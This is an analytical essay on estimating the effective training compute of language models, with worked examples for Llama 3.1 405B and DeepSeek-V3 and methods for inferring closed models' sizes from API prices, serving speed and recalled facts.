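The Gopher comparison is stronger evidence about developers than about algorithms. A date-based multiplier of 3× a year implies that the 2023 models were nine times as efficient as Gopher, but on HellaSwag they were only a tenth as efficient. The multiplier therefore overestimates their relative efficiency by a factor of about 90.

Differences of this size aren't unusual. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B and performed as well or better. The models came out five months apart, and a rate of 3× a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6 in that time. Methods don't explain the whole difference, since the chips differed and DeepSeek-V3's post-training used another model's outputs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares many developers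 and finds that developers at the extremes differed by 61× in the compute they needed for the same capability. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed by only 7.5× over the whole sample. Compute efficiency also varied considerably among models from a single developer.

These differences probably aren't random, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are, as Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Random differences would only make a yearly rate noisier, but these could also push it up or down.

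Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that better methods triple effective compute each year, which adds 4.8 points. In 2024, developer A trains a model and developer B trains one with ten times as much compute. In 2025, A trains a new model with ten times the compute of its 2024 model, and the new model scores 14.8 points higher. An analyst assumes that A and B had equally good methods in 2024, and so takes the difference between their scores as the effect of compute. The analyst then subtracts that difference from A's 14.8-point gain and attributes the rest to a year of better methods.

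| B's methods in 2024, compared with A's | Apparent effect of 10× compute | Points left for better methods | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally efficient | 10 points | 4.8 | 3× |
| Twice as efficient | 13 points | 1.8 | 1.4× |
| Half as efficient | 7 points | 7.8 | 13× |

The true rate is 3× in every row. If the developer with more compute also has better methods, the analyst overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates progress in methods. If it has worse methods, the analyst underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates progress in methods. This error is larger because the analyst also uses the understated effect of compute to convert the remaining points.

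Either pattern is plausible. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with better methods can release the leading model without a huge training run, while its rivals have to make up for weaker methods with scale. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When the true rate was 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and quality of methods, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

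Controlled experiments, which keep the methods fixed, give some indication of which case applies. In them, the exponent for how fast loss falls with more data is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. An understated exponent makes progress in methods look faster. If the gap is taken at face value, the logarithm of the yearly growth factor is nine times too high, so 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or 1.13× a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 study attributes the low exponent to the size of the models in its data. Ho nevertheless describes the objection as potentially devastating for his own estimate.

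The same problem affects nearly every rate estimated from published models. Experiments such as Patel's avoid it because the researchers set the compute themselves, but so far they have been run only at small scale.

### Applying the rate to a single model

A date-based multiplier is most defensible for a model whose training run was among the largest of its year, because the fitted rates partly reflect the growth of the largest runs. For a model pretrained on far less compute, without help from a stronger model, the small-scale evidence supports a rate of 1.6× to 1.9× a year.

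That lower rate doesn't apply to small models trained on a larger model's outputs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000× over its sample, with the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. This figure compares the capability of finished models, not recipes at a fixed amount of compute, so it is compatible with the idea that small models gain less. It also includes improvements specific to particular developers and models. For a small model trained on a larger model's outputs, estimators should use a catch-up rate or estimate its effective compute from its performance.

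The estimator should choose a baseline that comes after any major change of architecture, or name the older architecture the baseline uses. A 10× yearly rate estimated from benchmark scores includes gains from years of work on data aimed at similar tasks, so it is a poor guide to a model's loss on ordinary text or its ability in a neglected field.

The developer's methods must also be roughly typical for the date. At 10× a year, being six months ahead or behind changes the multiplier by a factor of 3.2. Neither a longer gap between baseline and release nor a narrower interval for the yearly rate reduces this error. The estimator should add it to the uncertainty separately or, if the developer is known to be unusually efficient or wasteful, replace the date-based multiplier with one based on the model's measured performance.

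## The effective compute of Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B suits a worked example because Meta disclosed everything the physical estimate needs. Training took 3.8e25 FLOP, and a yearly rate of algorithmic progress converts that into effective compute:

effective FLOP = physical FLOP × rate^(years since the baseline date).

Assuming algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 5e26 effective FLOP. Meta reports only physical compute, so this figure is an estimate.

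A reader can infer the baseline date from the 5e26 FLOP estimate. Dividing it by the model's training compute of 3.8e25 FLOP gives a multiplier of 13.2. If the multiplier grows 3× a year, it takes ln 13.2 / ln 3 = 2.35 years to reach that level. Meta released the model on 23 July 2024, so the implied baseline is the middle of March 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues published their Chinchilla results at the end of that month, which makes the paper a natural baseline, though the close dates don't prove that it was the intended one. Counting from the paper's publication gives 2.32 years, a multiplier of 12.8 and a total of 4.9e26 FLOP. The calculations below use the publication date as the baseline.

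### How far each choice moves the result

With the baseline fixed, the rate can move the answer by a factor of about 40:

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Multiplier | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Anson Ho's 80% range | 5.0 | 1.9e26 |
| 2.69× | Ho and colleagues, 2024, before rounding | 9.9 | 3.8e26 |
| 3× | The same, as usually quoted | 12.8 | 4.9e26 |
| 4.5× | Ryan Greenblatt's guess for all methods | 33 | 1.2e27 |
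| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | 64 | 2.4e27 |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess for all methods | 209 | 7.9e27 |

The 4.5× figure comes from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). In it, Greenblatt argues that the 3× rate describes only pretraining loss and that progress on useful tasks has been faster. He calls 4.5× a best guess from eyeballing the gains.

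Because the rate is raised to the power 2.32, a rate that is 10% too high makes the total 25% too high.

Holding the rate at 3× and moving the baseline has a similar effect:

| Baseline | Years before Llama's release | Multiplier | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own release, July 2024 | 0 | 1 | 3.8e25 |
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | 1.36 | 4.5 | 1.7e26 |
| Chinchilla paper, March 2022 | 2.32 | 12.8 | 4.9e26 |
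| Start of 2022 | 2.56 | 16.6 | 6.3e26 |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 4.15 | 96 | 3.6e27 |

The spread in the first table reflects uncertainty about the rate, since only one value can be right. The rows of the second table differ because they give the same model's effective compute in different units, so they can all be right.

At 3× a year, moving the baseline date by one month changes the total by about 10%. Moving the end date has the same effect, and using the release date is only a convention. Meta must have settled most of its pretraining methods before the training run, which lasted months. If it did so half a year before release, which is a guess, the total falls to 2.8e26. The release date is still the better choice with the 3× rate, because the 2024 study dated its models by publication.

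March 2022 is also an ambiguous baseline, because the Chinchilla paper came out that month. Ho and colleagues estimate that the paper's rule for balancing model size and data was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of ordinary progress, which is a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 at 3× a year. A smooth yearly rate spreads this gain over time, but a developer either followed the rule or didn't. "The methods of March 2022" could therefore mean training with or without the rule, and anyone making an estimate should state which they mean.

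### Combining the uncertainties

Errors in physical compute and in the rate are factors, so they are easiest to combine as logarithms:

log₁₀(effective) = log₁₀(physical) + t × log₁₀(rate),

where t is the number of years since the baseline. Let p be the half-width of the 90% interval for log₁₀(physical) and r the half-width for log₁₀(rate). If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on this scale, the half-width for the total is

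√(p² + (t × r)²).

Simply multiplying the two error factors would overstate the uncertainty, because both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

The value of p is about 0.5 for models Epoch AI labels "Confident", 1 for "Likely" and 1.5 for "Speculative". Each label describes the least certain of a model's recorded compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model with well-known compute can still have a less confident label. Labels also change, as with GPT-4, which Epoch AI's guide uses as its example of a "Speculative" estimate but whose 2.1e25 FLOP is marked "Likely" in Epoch AI's 2026 table of models. This change narrows the error band from 31× to 10×.

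The estimate for Llama doesn't need that allowance, because Meta reported all three quantities. The different ways of counting its operations gave 3.8e25 to 4.4e25 FLOP, so an uncertainty factor of 1.2 is enough to cover the range.

The rate's interval depends on which study one believes. The 2024 study's original 95% interval of 1.8× to 6.3× is a factor of about 1.9 on either side of its middle, or 1.7 at 90%. Over 2.32 years this grows to 3.4. Anson Ho's guess of 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, is a factor of 7.9 on either side at 90%, which grows to about 120. The last two columns show how far above or below the estimate the true value could be, at 90% confidence:

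| Physical compute | Known to within a factor of | Total error, 3× rate | Total error, 10× rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.2 | 3.4 | 120 |
| "Confident" | 3 | 5.2 | 140 |
| "Likely" | 10 | 14 | 200 |
| "Speculative" | 31 | 38 | 360 |

For Llama, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rate, so a more careful operation count would barely improve the estimate of the effective total. The 3× column gives a range of 1.4e26 to 1.7e27 FLOP.

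For a closed model, physical compute can contribute more of the variance than the rate does. With the narrow interval for the rate, physical compute contributes slightly less than half of the variance for a "Confident" model, 78% for a "Likely" one and 89% for a "Speculative" one. With the wide interval, the rate contributes most of the variance in every row.

The updated 95% interval for the 3× estimate runs from 1.5× to 64×, which is too lopsided for this shortcut. Putting its endpoints directly into the formula gives totals of 9.7e25 and 5.9e29 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude apart.

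All of these ranges assume that Meta's methods were typical for July 2024. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds a 61-fold gap between the most and least efficient developers, or a factor of 7.8 on either side of the middle. Crudely treating this gap as a 90% range raises Llama's total error at the 3× rate from a factor of 3.4 to a factor of 11 and widens the range to 4.4e25–5.3e27 FLOP. Differences between developers then contribute more to the range's width than uncertainty in the rate does.

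### A test on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama and has an equally well-documented physical total. The date-based method gives:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Physical compute | 3.8e25 | 3.3e24 |
| Multiplier, 3× a year from March 2022 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Effective compute by date | 4.9e26 | 6.7e25 |
| ECI score | 128 | 132 |

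DeepSeek-V3 scores 132 in Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3*, higher than the 128 Llama scores in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. Yet this estimate gives DeepSeek-V3 a seventh of Llama's effective compute, so we would expect it to be clearly weaker.

The index is a fair test because its scores don't depend on release dates or compute, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* confirms. But the scores have sizeable errors. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o's score of 129 a 90% interval of 127 to 133. If the errors for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 are about as large and independent of each other, there is roughly a 90% chance that DeepSeek-V3's true score is higher than Llama's.

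For the date-based ratio to be right, though, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be well behind Llama 3.1 405B. We can estimate how far from the Llama family. Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, scores 121, and Llama 3.1 405B took about six times as much compute and scores 7 points more. At that rate, a model with a seventh of Llama 3.1 405B's effective compute should score about 120. This would put DeepSeek-V3 slightly below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 122. DeepSeek-V3 actually scores 12 points more than predicted. Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, so the difference amounts to two years of progress.

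Benchmark tuning could explain part of DeepSeek-V3's 4-point lead. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do, and DeepSeek may have done this more than Meta. DeepSeek-V3 also learned from the outputs of an R1-series model, and its 3.3e24 FLOP doesn't include the compute used to train that model. But even if these advantages account for the whole lead and the models are really equal, the date-based ratio is still wrong by a factor of seven.

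Assuming a different yearly rate of improvement can't fix this problem. Even to make the two totals equal, methods would have to improve about 300-fold a year, because five months of progress would have to offset an 11.5-fold difference in physical compute. The models differ mostly in the quality of each developer's training recipe, which can't be inferred from a release date.

Taken at face value, the 4-point lead corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in compute on the Llama scale. Meta would have needed about 1.1e26 FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3 with its own recipe, so DeepSeek's multiplier relative to Llama is about 32. The dates alone imply a multiplier of 1.6. The 32 is a loose estimate because the conversion from points to compute is based on only two models, and the later one probably also had better post-training. If compute accounted for less than the full 7-point gain between them, DeepSeek's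 lead corresponds to a factor of more than 2.8.

Date-based totals therefore can't rank models from different developers, even when the models' physical totals are accurate. They are safer for describing how the largest runs grew over several years, because the differences between developers may average out.

### Why Llama's multiplier is probably too high

The test shows that the ratio is wrong, but not which model's figure causes the error. Much of the error could come from the figure for DeepSeek-V3, whose recipe was unusually efficient. But Meta's choices suggest that 12.8 is too high for Llama.

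In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta says it chose a standard dense Transformer over a mixture-of-experts model to keep training stable. It also used a fairly simple post-training procedure instead of more complex reinforcement learning. These choices were sensible for a company risking months on 16,384 chips, but they gave up efficiency gains that are included in a date-based multiplier. Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts designs alone start at about 2×.

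Llama's balance between model size and data was not new either. Its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens fall between two recommendations in Hoffmann and colleagues' March 2022 paper. One of the paper's methods recommends 520 billion parameters and 13.4 trillion tokens for a budget of about 4e25 FLOP. Another recommends 280 billion parameters and 20.1 trillion tokens for slightly less compute. A developer following the paper with Meta's chips would have chosen a similar balance.

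Meta also filtered and curated its training text more carefully than for earlier Llama models, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. So the true multiplier is above 1. If better data tripled efficiency and the other changes had no net effect, Llama's effective compute would be 1.1e26 FLOP, less than a quarter of the usual figure.

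Comparing Llama with GPT-4 gives a rough check. GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, so Llama had 1.8 times as much physical compute. Sixteen months of progress at 3× a year should have raised Llama's advantage to 8× in effective compute, or about 8 index points at the Llama family's exchange rate. Llama is only 2 points ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 6 ahead of the June version, which corresponds to 1.7 and 4.9 times GPT-4's effective compute. If GPT-4 had a typical multiplier for its date, Llama's total on the March 2022 baseline would be between 1e26 and 3e26 FLOP.

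That range is uncertain because the March version of GPT-4 has a 90% interval of 121.5 to 134, and its compute figure is an estimate from outside OpenAI. OpenAI may also have had better methods than its rivals in 2023, since GPT-4 led the index for about a year. A higher multiplier for GPT-4 would raise Llama's total, possibly back to 5e26.

The best argument on the other side is that Llama ranked second at release among the 67 models Epoch AI tracked, level with GPT-4o and 2 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A plain recipe evidently didn't leave Meta far behind. But nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows how much compute those two models took, so Llama may have kept up through efficiency or through scale. If both used about as much compute as Llama, GPT-4o's multiplier was about the same as Llama's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was about 1.7 times as high, so Llama's recipe would have been close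 to typical for a leading developer.

The right number for reproducing a forecast that uses 3× a year is still 4.9e26 FLOP. A range of 1e26 to 5e26 FLOP is easier to defend as an estimate of how much compute the methods of March 2022 would have needed to match Llama.

### Errors to look for

The most common mistake is to compare totals that have different baselines. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a median estimate of 1e36 FLOP for training an AI that can do all cognitive work, "using 2020 algorithms". That is about two billion times Llama's 4.9e26, but the Llama total uses a different baseline. On a May 2020 baseline, Llama has 3.6e27 effective FLOP, and the estimate is about 280 million times that.

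Even a single calculation can mix two baselines. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* forecasts when developers will have enough effective compute for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Its formula sets the compute multiplier to 1 in 2022, but a footnote states the compute requirement in terms of 2023 algorithms. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3 each year, this mismatch would overstate the available compute relative to the requirement by a factor of three.

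Physical and effective totals are also easy to confuse because both are written in FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 at 5.0e26 FLOP of physical compute, which is almost exactly Llama's effective total. With the March 2022 baseline and the same 3× rate, Grok 4's effective total would be about 1.8e28 FLOP, 37 times Llama's.

Some estimates count the growth in physical compute twice. Redwood Research expects physical compute to grow 3.5× a year and methods to improve 4.5× a year, so that effective compute grows 16× a year. Suppose a developer trains a successor to Llama 3.1 405B one year later with 3.5 times the compute, or 1.3e26 FLOP. Measured relative to Llama's methods, the successor's effective compute is 4.5 times that, or 6e26 FLOP. Multiplying 1.3e26 by 16 instead gives 2.1e27, which is too high because the 16× already includes the 3.5× growth in physical compute.

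The same error is harder to notice when the compute figure comes from a database. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, using the compute that models of known size needed to score as well. For leading models from 2024, it used comparison models that were about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. The resulting estimate is already close to effective compute measured against those models. Applying a multiplier that starts in March 2022 would count more than two years of progress on top of a figure that already reflects the model's performance. Epoch AI marks the entries it estimated this way, so this is easy to check.

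Applying a pretraining rate to gains from post-training is harder to spot, because many authors drop the distinction. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, for example, cites the 2024 study as showing that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, although the study measured loss on held-out text. DeepSeek-R1 shows how much this can matter. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3's base model, released it 25 days later and added at most a few percent to the compute. The date-based method therefore gives R1 about 10% more effective compute than DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*, the original R1 scores 139, 7 points above DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 405B also scores 7 points above Llama 3 70B, but Meta used six times as much compute to train it.

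## Inferring a closed model's size from its API price

Developers of closed models usually disclose neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, which leaves 6ND without its inputs. They do publish prices. Customers reach these models through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes text from the customer's software and returns the model's answer, and they pay per million tokens. A larger model takes more chip time per token, so forecasters have tried to work back from the price to the model's size, and from there to its training compute:

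price → serving cost → active parameters → training tokens → 6ND.

Each step in estimating training compute from an API price needs a number that outsiders rarely have. To estimate the serving cost from the price, they have to guess the developer's mark-up. To estimate the parameter count from the serving cost, they need the rental price and utilisation of the chips. To estimate training compute from the parameter count, they also need the number of training tokens, which is usually a guess based on other models.

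### The cost of an input token

Reading a prompt takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP per token, where N counts active parameters. The chips can process all the tokens of a prompt together, which gives them so much arithmetic to do that arithmetic sets the pace. The cost is the chip time multiplied by the rental price:

cost per million input tokens = 2N × 10^6 / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation) × chip price per second.

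The price can be about ten times this cost, as it is for Qwen3 Coder, an open model from Alibaba. The model has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, so processing a million input tokens takes 7e16 FLOP. An H100 working in FP8 at 50% utilisation needs about 71 seconds for that, which costs $0.04 at $2 an hour. DeepInfra, which hosts open models at fairly low prices, has listed the model at $0.40 per million input tokens.

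Treating the price as the cost of the arithmetic alone would imply that the model had 350 billion active parameters, ten times the real number. One plausible reason for the gap is that the chips stand partly idle when demand is low. Profit is unlikely to explain most of it, because other companies can host the same model and undercut DeepInfra. The formula also leaves out attention between tokens, which adds a lot of computation for long prompts.

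### Why output tokens are different

A model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the conversation so far. One reading of the parameters can serve many conversations at once, but each conversation needs its own cache, and memory can hold only a limited number of caches.

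For example, Qwen3 Coder can run on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total. In FP8, the parameters occupy 480 GB, leaving 160 GB for caches. Reading all 640 GB at full speed (about 27 terabytes per second for the eight chips) takes 24 milliseconds and gives each conversation one new token. At the same rental price, the server costs $16 an hour.

| Cache per conversation | Conversations that fit | Memory cost per million output tokens | Arithmetic alone |
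|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 40 | $2.65 | $0.04 |
| 1 GB | 160 | $0.66 | $0.04 |

DeepInfra's listed price for output was $1.60. The calculation is simplified, and large hosts spread a model over more chips to fit more conversations, but it shows why the number of active parameters hardly affects the cost here. Doubling the active parameters would add four cents of arithmetic, which the chips could do while waiting for data from memory, while doubling the total parameters would mean buying a bigger server. Each token uses only a few experts, but 40 conversations together use nearly all of them, so the chips have to read almost the whole model.

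Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when the chips process enough tokens at once. Epoch AI estimates this threshold at about 300 tokens for a dense model on H100s. It would be around 4,000 for a model as sparse as Qwen3 Coder, which has 14 times as many total parameters as active ones.

Epoch AI applied this reasoning to GPT-4, assuming the widely reported design of 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts, two of them active. For reading prompts or generating text slowly, such a model costs about as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters. For fast generation, it behaves more like a dense model with 950 billion. That figure is a weighted average of the dense-model sizes that would match GPT-4 on memory traffic (1.8 trillion), the delay of passing through 120 layers (400 billion) and communication between chips (635 billion). Epoch AI concludes that the speed at which a developer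 serves a model is a better guide to its total parameters than to its active ones.

The 6ND estimate of training compute requires N, the number of active parameters. About 3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters are active, compared with reportedly about 15% of GPT-4's. Even a perfect estimate of a model's total parameters would therefore leave a fivefold uncertainty in N.

### From parameters to training compute

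Suppose a closed model costs $5 per million input tokens, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 does. The table uses the same chip, utilisation and rental price as the Qwen3 Coder example, but varies the ratio of the price to the cost of the arithmetic, which was ten for Qwen3 Coder. The last two columns estimate training compute as 6ND, with different assumptions about training tokens.

| Price relative to cost of arithmetic | Active parameters | 6ND with 25 trillion tokens | 6ND with 40 tokens per parameter |
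|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,450B | 6.7e26 | 4.8e27 |
| 10 | 445B | 6.7e25 | 4.8e25 |
| 30 | 148B | 2.2e25 | 5.3e24 |
| 100 | 45B | 6.7e24 | 4.8e23 |

In the last column, training tokens are proportional to parameters. If D = kN, then

training compute = 6 × N × kN = 6kN²,

and any error in the size is squared. An estimate of N that is 3 times too high makes the compute 9 times too high, and a tenfold error makes it a hundredfold one.

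Forecasters who assume a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters have little reason to expect it to hold across models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on about 2,500 per active parameter. Thompson (2026), who keeps a public table of model sizes, starts from a ratio but adjusts it using what the developer has disclosed about chips, training time and data. His list of ratios ranges from 1.7, based on the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, to 80,000 for a very small model from 2026.

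It is usually better to assume a token count typical of the release date. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Trinity Large and the two DeepSeek-V4 models differ by up to a factor of 31 in active parameters, but all were trained on 15 to 33 trillion tokens. With D fixed in that range, a threefold error in N leads to a roughly threefold error in estimated compute. The token count is still a guess for a closed developer, because it may have much more data or repeat it more often.

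### How closely prices follow size

Open models can be used to test the link between price and size, because their sizes are public and many companies sell access to the same model. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), by Aaron Scher, compared these companies' prices around the end of 2024, averaging input and output prices at a ratio of three input tokens to one output token. Llama 3.1 70B cost from $0.20 to $2.90 per million tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B from $0.90 to $9.50.

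Scher used the lowest price for each of nine dense models to approximate the cost of serving it. The fitted line started at $0.03 and rose by $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. The most expensive host charged $2.90 for Llama 3.1 70B, which on that line would suggest a model with 1.4 trillion parameters, 20 times its real size.

For a closed model, the line gives the largest dense model that could be sold at the same price without a loss, assuming the cheapest hosts were breaking even. This ceiling was 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Scher thought both were well above the real sizes. He also estimated the mark-up on the original GPT-4, treating it as equivalent to a dense model of 950 billion parameters. OpenAI had charged about 18 times the serving cost if the cheapest hosts' prices reflect cost, or twice the cost if Microsoft Azure's prices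 do.

Sparse models also complicate the estimate. For three of the five that Scher checked, the lowest price matched that of a dense model whose size fell between the sparse model's active and total parameter counts. The other two cost more than a dense model with the same total parameter count would have.

Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (2026), fitted price as a power of model size. Their data covered about 276 models from the website LLM Stats, with prices as of 20 April 2026, and the fit used those with known parameter counts. They preferred input prices because reasoning models make output prices harder to interpret. The correlation between size and input price was 0.38 for models from 2024, 0.55 for 2025 and 0.80 for 2026. On logarithmic scales, size explained 53%, 45% and 58% of the variation in price for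 the same three groups of models.

They then ran the fits backwards to estimate the sizes of closed models:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Implied parameters | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6T | 0.2T–12T |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74T | 10T–530T |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11T | 3.5T–38T |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 17T | 5T–54T |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46T | 14T–150T |
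| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 144,560T | 20,302T–1,029,328T |

Premoli and his co-authors call the last estimate likely inaccurate and say that the method works only within the range of the data. But the Opus estimate is also far outside that range, since the largest open models have between one and two trillion parameters.

GPT-5.4 costs more than GPT-5.2, yet the method's estimate of its size is 6.5 times smaller. This is because the method uses a different fit for each year, and GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The estimates in the table imply that doubling the price multiplies the estimated size by about 8 under the 2025 fit and by 4 under the 2026 fit. If training tokens are proportional to parameters, doubling the price would multiply estimated training compute by roughly 70 under the 2025 fit and by 16 under the 2026 fit.

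The size estimate is this sensitive to price partly because it comes from inverting a fit that predicts price from size. This attributes a high price entirely to size, although some of it is usually mark-up. Fitting size as a function of price would allow for the mark-up, and the reported statistics for 2026 imply that doubling the price would then raise the estimate by a factor of only 2.2.

The bigger problem is that the fit comes mostly from open models, whose hosts compete with one another, while closed models don't face that competition. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from Microsoft Azure and the API marketplace OpenRouter, finds that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. If Opus 4.6 costs ten times what an open model of its size would, the 2026 fit overstates its size by a factor of 100, and the corrected estimate is about 460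 billion parameters. This correction is rough, because equally intelligent models can differ in size. Still, ignoring mark-ups biases estimates upwards, which fits Anthropic's statement that public estimates of its models' training compute have typically been too high.

### The 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known estimates of this kind used serving speed as well as price. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, started from OpenAI's prices per million output tokens, which were $60 for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second per user, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than 55.

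Speed is useful evidence of a model's size because the developer's mark-up doesn't affect it. A very large model is hard to serve at 150 tokens per second, because splitting the work over more chips adds delays as they exchange data. Erdil used a cost model built at Epoch AI to calculate how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4, at $3 per chip-hour. GPT-4o's speed and price were consistent with a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

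Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens and ran at about 60 tokens per second. With a very well-optimised setup, Anthropic might have served a model as large as the original GPT-4 at that speed and broken even. But Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a substantial profit, and Sonnet hardly slowed down with long inputs, so he guessed that it had 400 billion parameters.

These estimates are a tenth and a seventh of the ceilings that Scher calculated at about the same time. They are consistent with the ceilings, which assume no profit, but the gap shows how little one can infer about a model's size from its price without assuming a mark-up.

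Erdil wanted to know how large the models were, and an estimate within a factor of two is good enough for that purpose. Training compute is less certain because it also depends on how many parameters are active for each token. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 1.8e25 FLOP with a dense design, or 2.3e24 FLOP with an eighth of the parameters active.

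The estimates are also an outdated guide to the size of leading models. Erdil expected the next generation to match or exceed GPT-4, and thought it 80% likely that most of those models would have more parameters. According to Thompson, xAI's chief executive said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model.

### Price changes without a change in size

Prices can fall sharply while a model's size stays the same. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens, and said it was the same model running on more efficient software. An 80% price cut would imply a model 25 times smaller under Premoli and colleagues' 2026 fit.

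Price cuts like this usually come with a new model name, so they are easy to mistake for a change in size. When Scher collected his data, Amazon's cloud service charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B. The newer model has the same number of parameters and was trained on at least as many tokens, so its lower price is not evidence of less training compute.

Although customers pay more for better models, price can't measure effective compute directly, without an estimate of size, when the models come from different dates, because the cost of reaching a given score falls over time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured this fall in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks, which gave the cost of running each model on each benchmark. They then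 estimated how fast that cost fell for a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

Consider two models, released a year apart, that get the same score on GPQA Diamond. Judged by that score, they have the same effective compute, but the newer one costs about a fifth as much to run. A forecaster who assumed that effective compute was proportional to price would estimate that the newer model had a fifth of the older one's effective compute.

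The fall in cost has several causes. To remove most of the effect of shrinking mark-ups, Gundlach and his co-authors looked only at open models, whose costs fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on AIME. Adjusting for hardware costs, which they took to fall 30% a year, left 3.2× and 3.3×. They attribute this remainder to better algorithms, broadly defined to include data, distillation and sparse designs.

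This is similar to the 3× a year that forecasters use for training, but it can't be used as a compute multiplier because it measures savings in running a finished model rather than in training one. The two kinds of savings can move in opposite directions, as when a developer trains a smaller model on far more text to make it cheaper to run.

The 3× also depends on which models the analysis includes. With every open model in the data, instead of only those that improved on earlier ones, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85×. This means that costs rose slightly, although the interval of 0.4× to 1.7× includes 1×, which would mean no change.

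Running the highest-scoring model of the day on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length. A reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer, so readers can't tell what its performance costs from the price list alone. Many customers also pay less than the list price, because developers charge about a tenth of the usual rate for input that the system has recently processed and stored.

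### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the number of obscure facts it can recall, rather than from its price. Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, the year in which a small museum opened can't be worked out, so a model has to store it in its parameters. Earlier studies suggest that a parameter holds only about two to four bits of such knowledge, so the number of these facts a model can recall should indicate how many parameters it has.

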